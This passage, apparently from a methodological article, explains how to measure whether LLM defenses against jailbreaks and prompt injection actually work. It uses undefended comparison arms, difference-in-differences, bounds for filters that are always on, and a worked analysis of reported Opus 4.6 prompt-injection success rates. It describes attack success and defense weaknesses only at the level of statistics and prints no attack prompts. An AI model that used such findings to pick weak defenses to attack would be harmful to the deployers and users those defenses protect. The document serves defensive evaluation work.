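Leaving out the undefended arm to save money often saves only a modest amount. One undefended arm can serve every defense in a study, so testing five defenses takes six arms instead of five. It can also be smaller than the others. Suppose a developer has already run 1,000 attacks in each defended cell, and all the ASRs are near 30%. Running 250 attacks in each undefended cell would estimate the DiD to within about 9 percentage points, compared with about 6 for 1,000 attacks.

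The comparison takes more compute when it requires training another model. Xu and colleagues used 118 GPU-hours for their main table of seven attacks and eight defenses. They suggest replacing the matched twin with an independently trained clean model that has the same design and training recipe. For four of the defenses, this changed the estimates by an average of only 0.12 to 0.68 points. For the other four, the average error was 1.58 to 6.79 points, so a developer would need to average over several models.

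Developers may also worry that undefended results could show attackers what to try once they get past a filter. But they can publish a success rate without publishing the successful attacks. Pratap and colleagues released their attack prompts but withheld the models' harmful answers. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), a study of eleven defenses on six models, acknowledges that its results could point attackers to the weakest defenses. The researchers used only jailbreak prompts that were already public, and released their logs so that others could check the results.

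If even the rates are too sensitive to publish, an outside evaluator could examine all four cells and publish only the baseline shift and the DiD, with their confidence intervals. Readers couldn't calculate shares or odds from these figures, so the evaluator should also report whether the conclusion holds on those scales.

Sometimes the evaluator has no access to an undefended system, usually because a vendor's filter is always on. The evaluator can still report how often the filter blocks an attack, if the blocks are visible. For a filter that can only block, the undefended ASR must lie within this range:

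defended ASR ≤ undefended ASR ≤ defended ASR + share of attacks blocked

It equals the lower limit if every blocked attack would have failed anyway, and the upper limit if every one would have succeeded. This also limits the DiD:

−(share blocked in the new condition) ≤ DiD ≤ share blocked in the old condition

If a filter blocks 30% of old attacks and 10% of new ones, the DiD is between −10 and +30 points. This range includes zero, so the drop in blocks doesn't establish that the filter adds less protection against new attacks. The filter may have been blocking old attacks that the model would have refused anyway.

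At a minimum, developers can state which comparisons they made. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety checklist for models with public weights, including a box for whether the developer compared the model's safety with the base model's. If developers also gave a reason for each unchecked box, readers could tell whether nobody ran the test or the developer kept the result private.

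### Checking one claim from start to verdict

A reader can check most claims about a change in safety with six questions:

1. What does the claim say caused the change?
2. Which of the four cells are available?
3. Did anything else change along with the condition?
4. Did the attacks work without the defense?
5. How much of the change is baseline shift, and how much is DiD?
6. Could noise, scoring errors or extra refusals explain the result?

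VentureBeat's account of Opus 4.6 contains a good claim to test. In a limited coding environment, a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts, even without safeguards. The same attack often succeeded when the agent used a graphical interface, where it had broken through in 57.1% of cases by the 200th attempt with safeguards on. VentureBeat attributes the difference to the type of system, but someone who saw only the 57.1% might conclude that the safeguards had failed.

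VentureBeat's figures fill three of the four cells. If the safeguards can only stop attacks, the fourth must be 0%, because there were no successful attacks to stop.

| After up to 200 attempts | Coding environment | Graphical interface |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 0% | 78.6% |
| With safeguards | 0% (inferred) | 57.1% |
| Defense effect | 0 | −21.5 |

The two systems may differ in more than their interface. VentureBeat says the graphical system had extended thinking enabled, which lets the model reason for longer, but doesn't say whether the coding environment did. The attack may also have needed changes to work through a screen instead of code.

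Because the attack never worked in the coding environment, the results there can't show how strong the safeguards are. The rise of 57.1 points in the defended ASR can still be split into a baseline shift of 78.6 points and a DiD of −21.5, so the baseline shift accounts for more than the whole rise. The DiD is negative only because the safeguards had working attacks to stop outside the coding environment, so it isn't evidence that they became stronger, as a negative DiD normally would be.

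The safeguards' benefit is less certain than the percentages suggest. If the test counted each scenario once and had fewer than about 150 scenarios, the total must have been a multiple of 14, because no other total gives both 78.6% and 57.1% after rounding. With 14 scenarios, the attack would have succeeded in 11 without safeguards and 8 with them. Even if the safeguards changed only three outcomes, all from success to failure, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.25. A larger multiple would make the evidence stronger, so a reader should look up the number of scenarios before relying on the 21.5-point difference. Scoring errors and extra refusals could also have affected that difference. Checking for them would require hand-labeled outputs and a set of harmless tasks in both arms.

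The figures therefore partly support VentureBeat's claim. The attack became more successful because the undefended risk rose, not because the safeguards stopped working. But the figures don't establish that the graphical interface caused the rise, because extended thinking or changes to the attack could have contributed. To test whether it did, an evaluator would run the same attack goals on both systems, with extended thinking on and off, and include some attacks that succeed in the coding environment.
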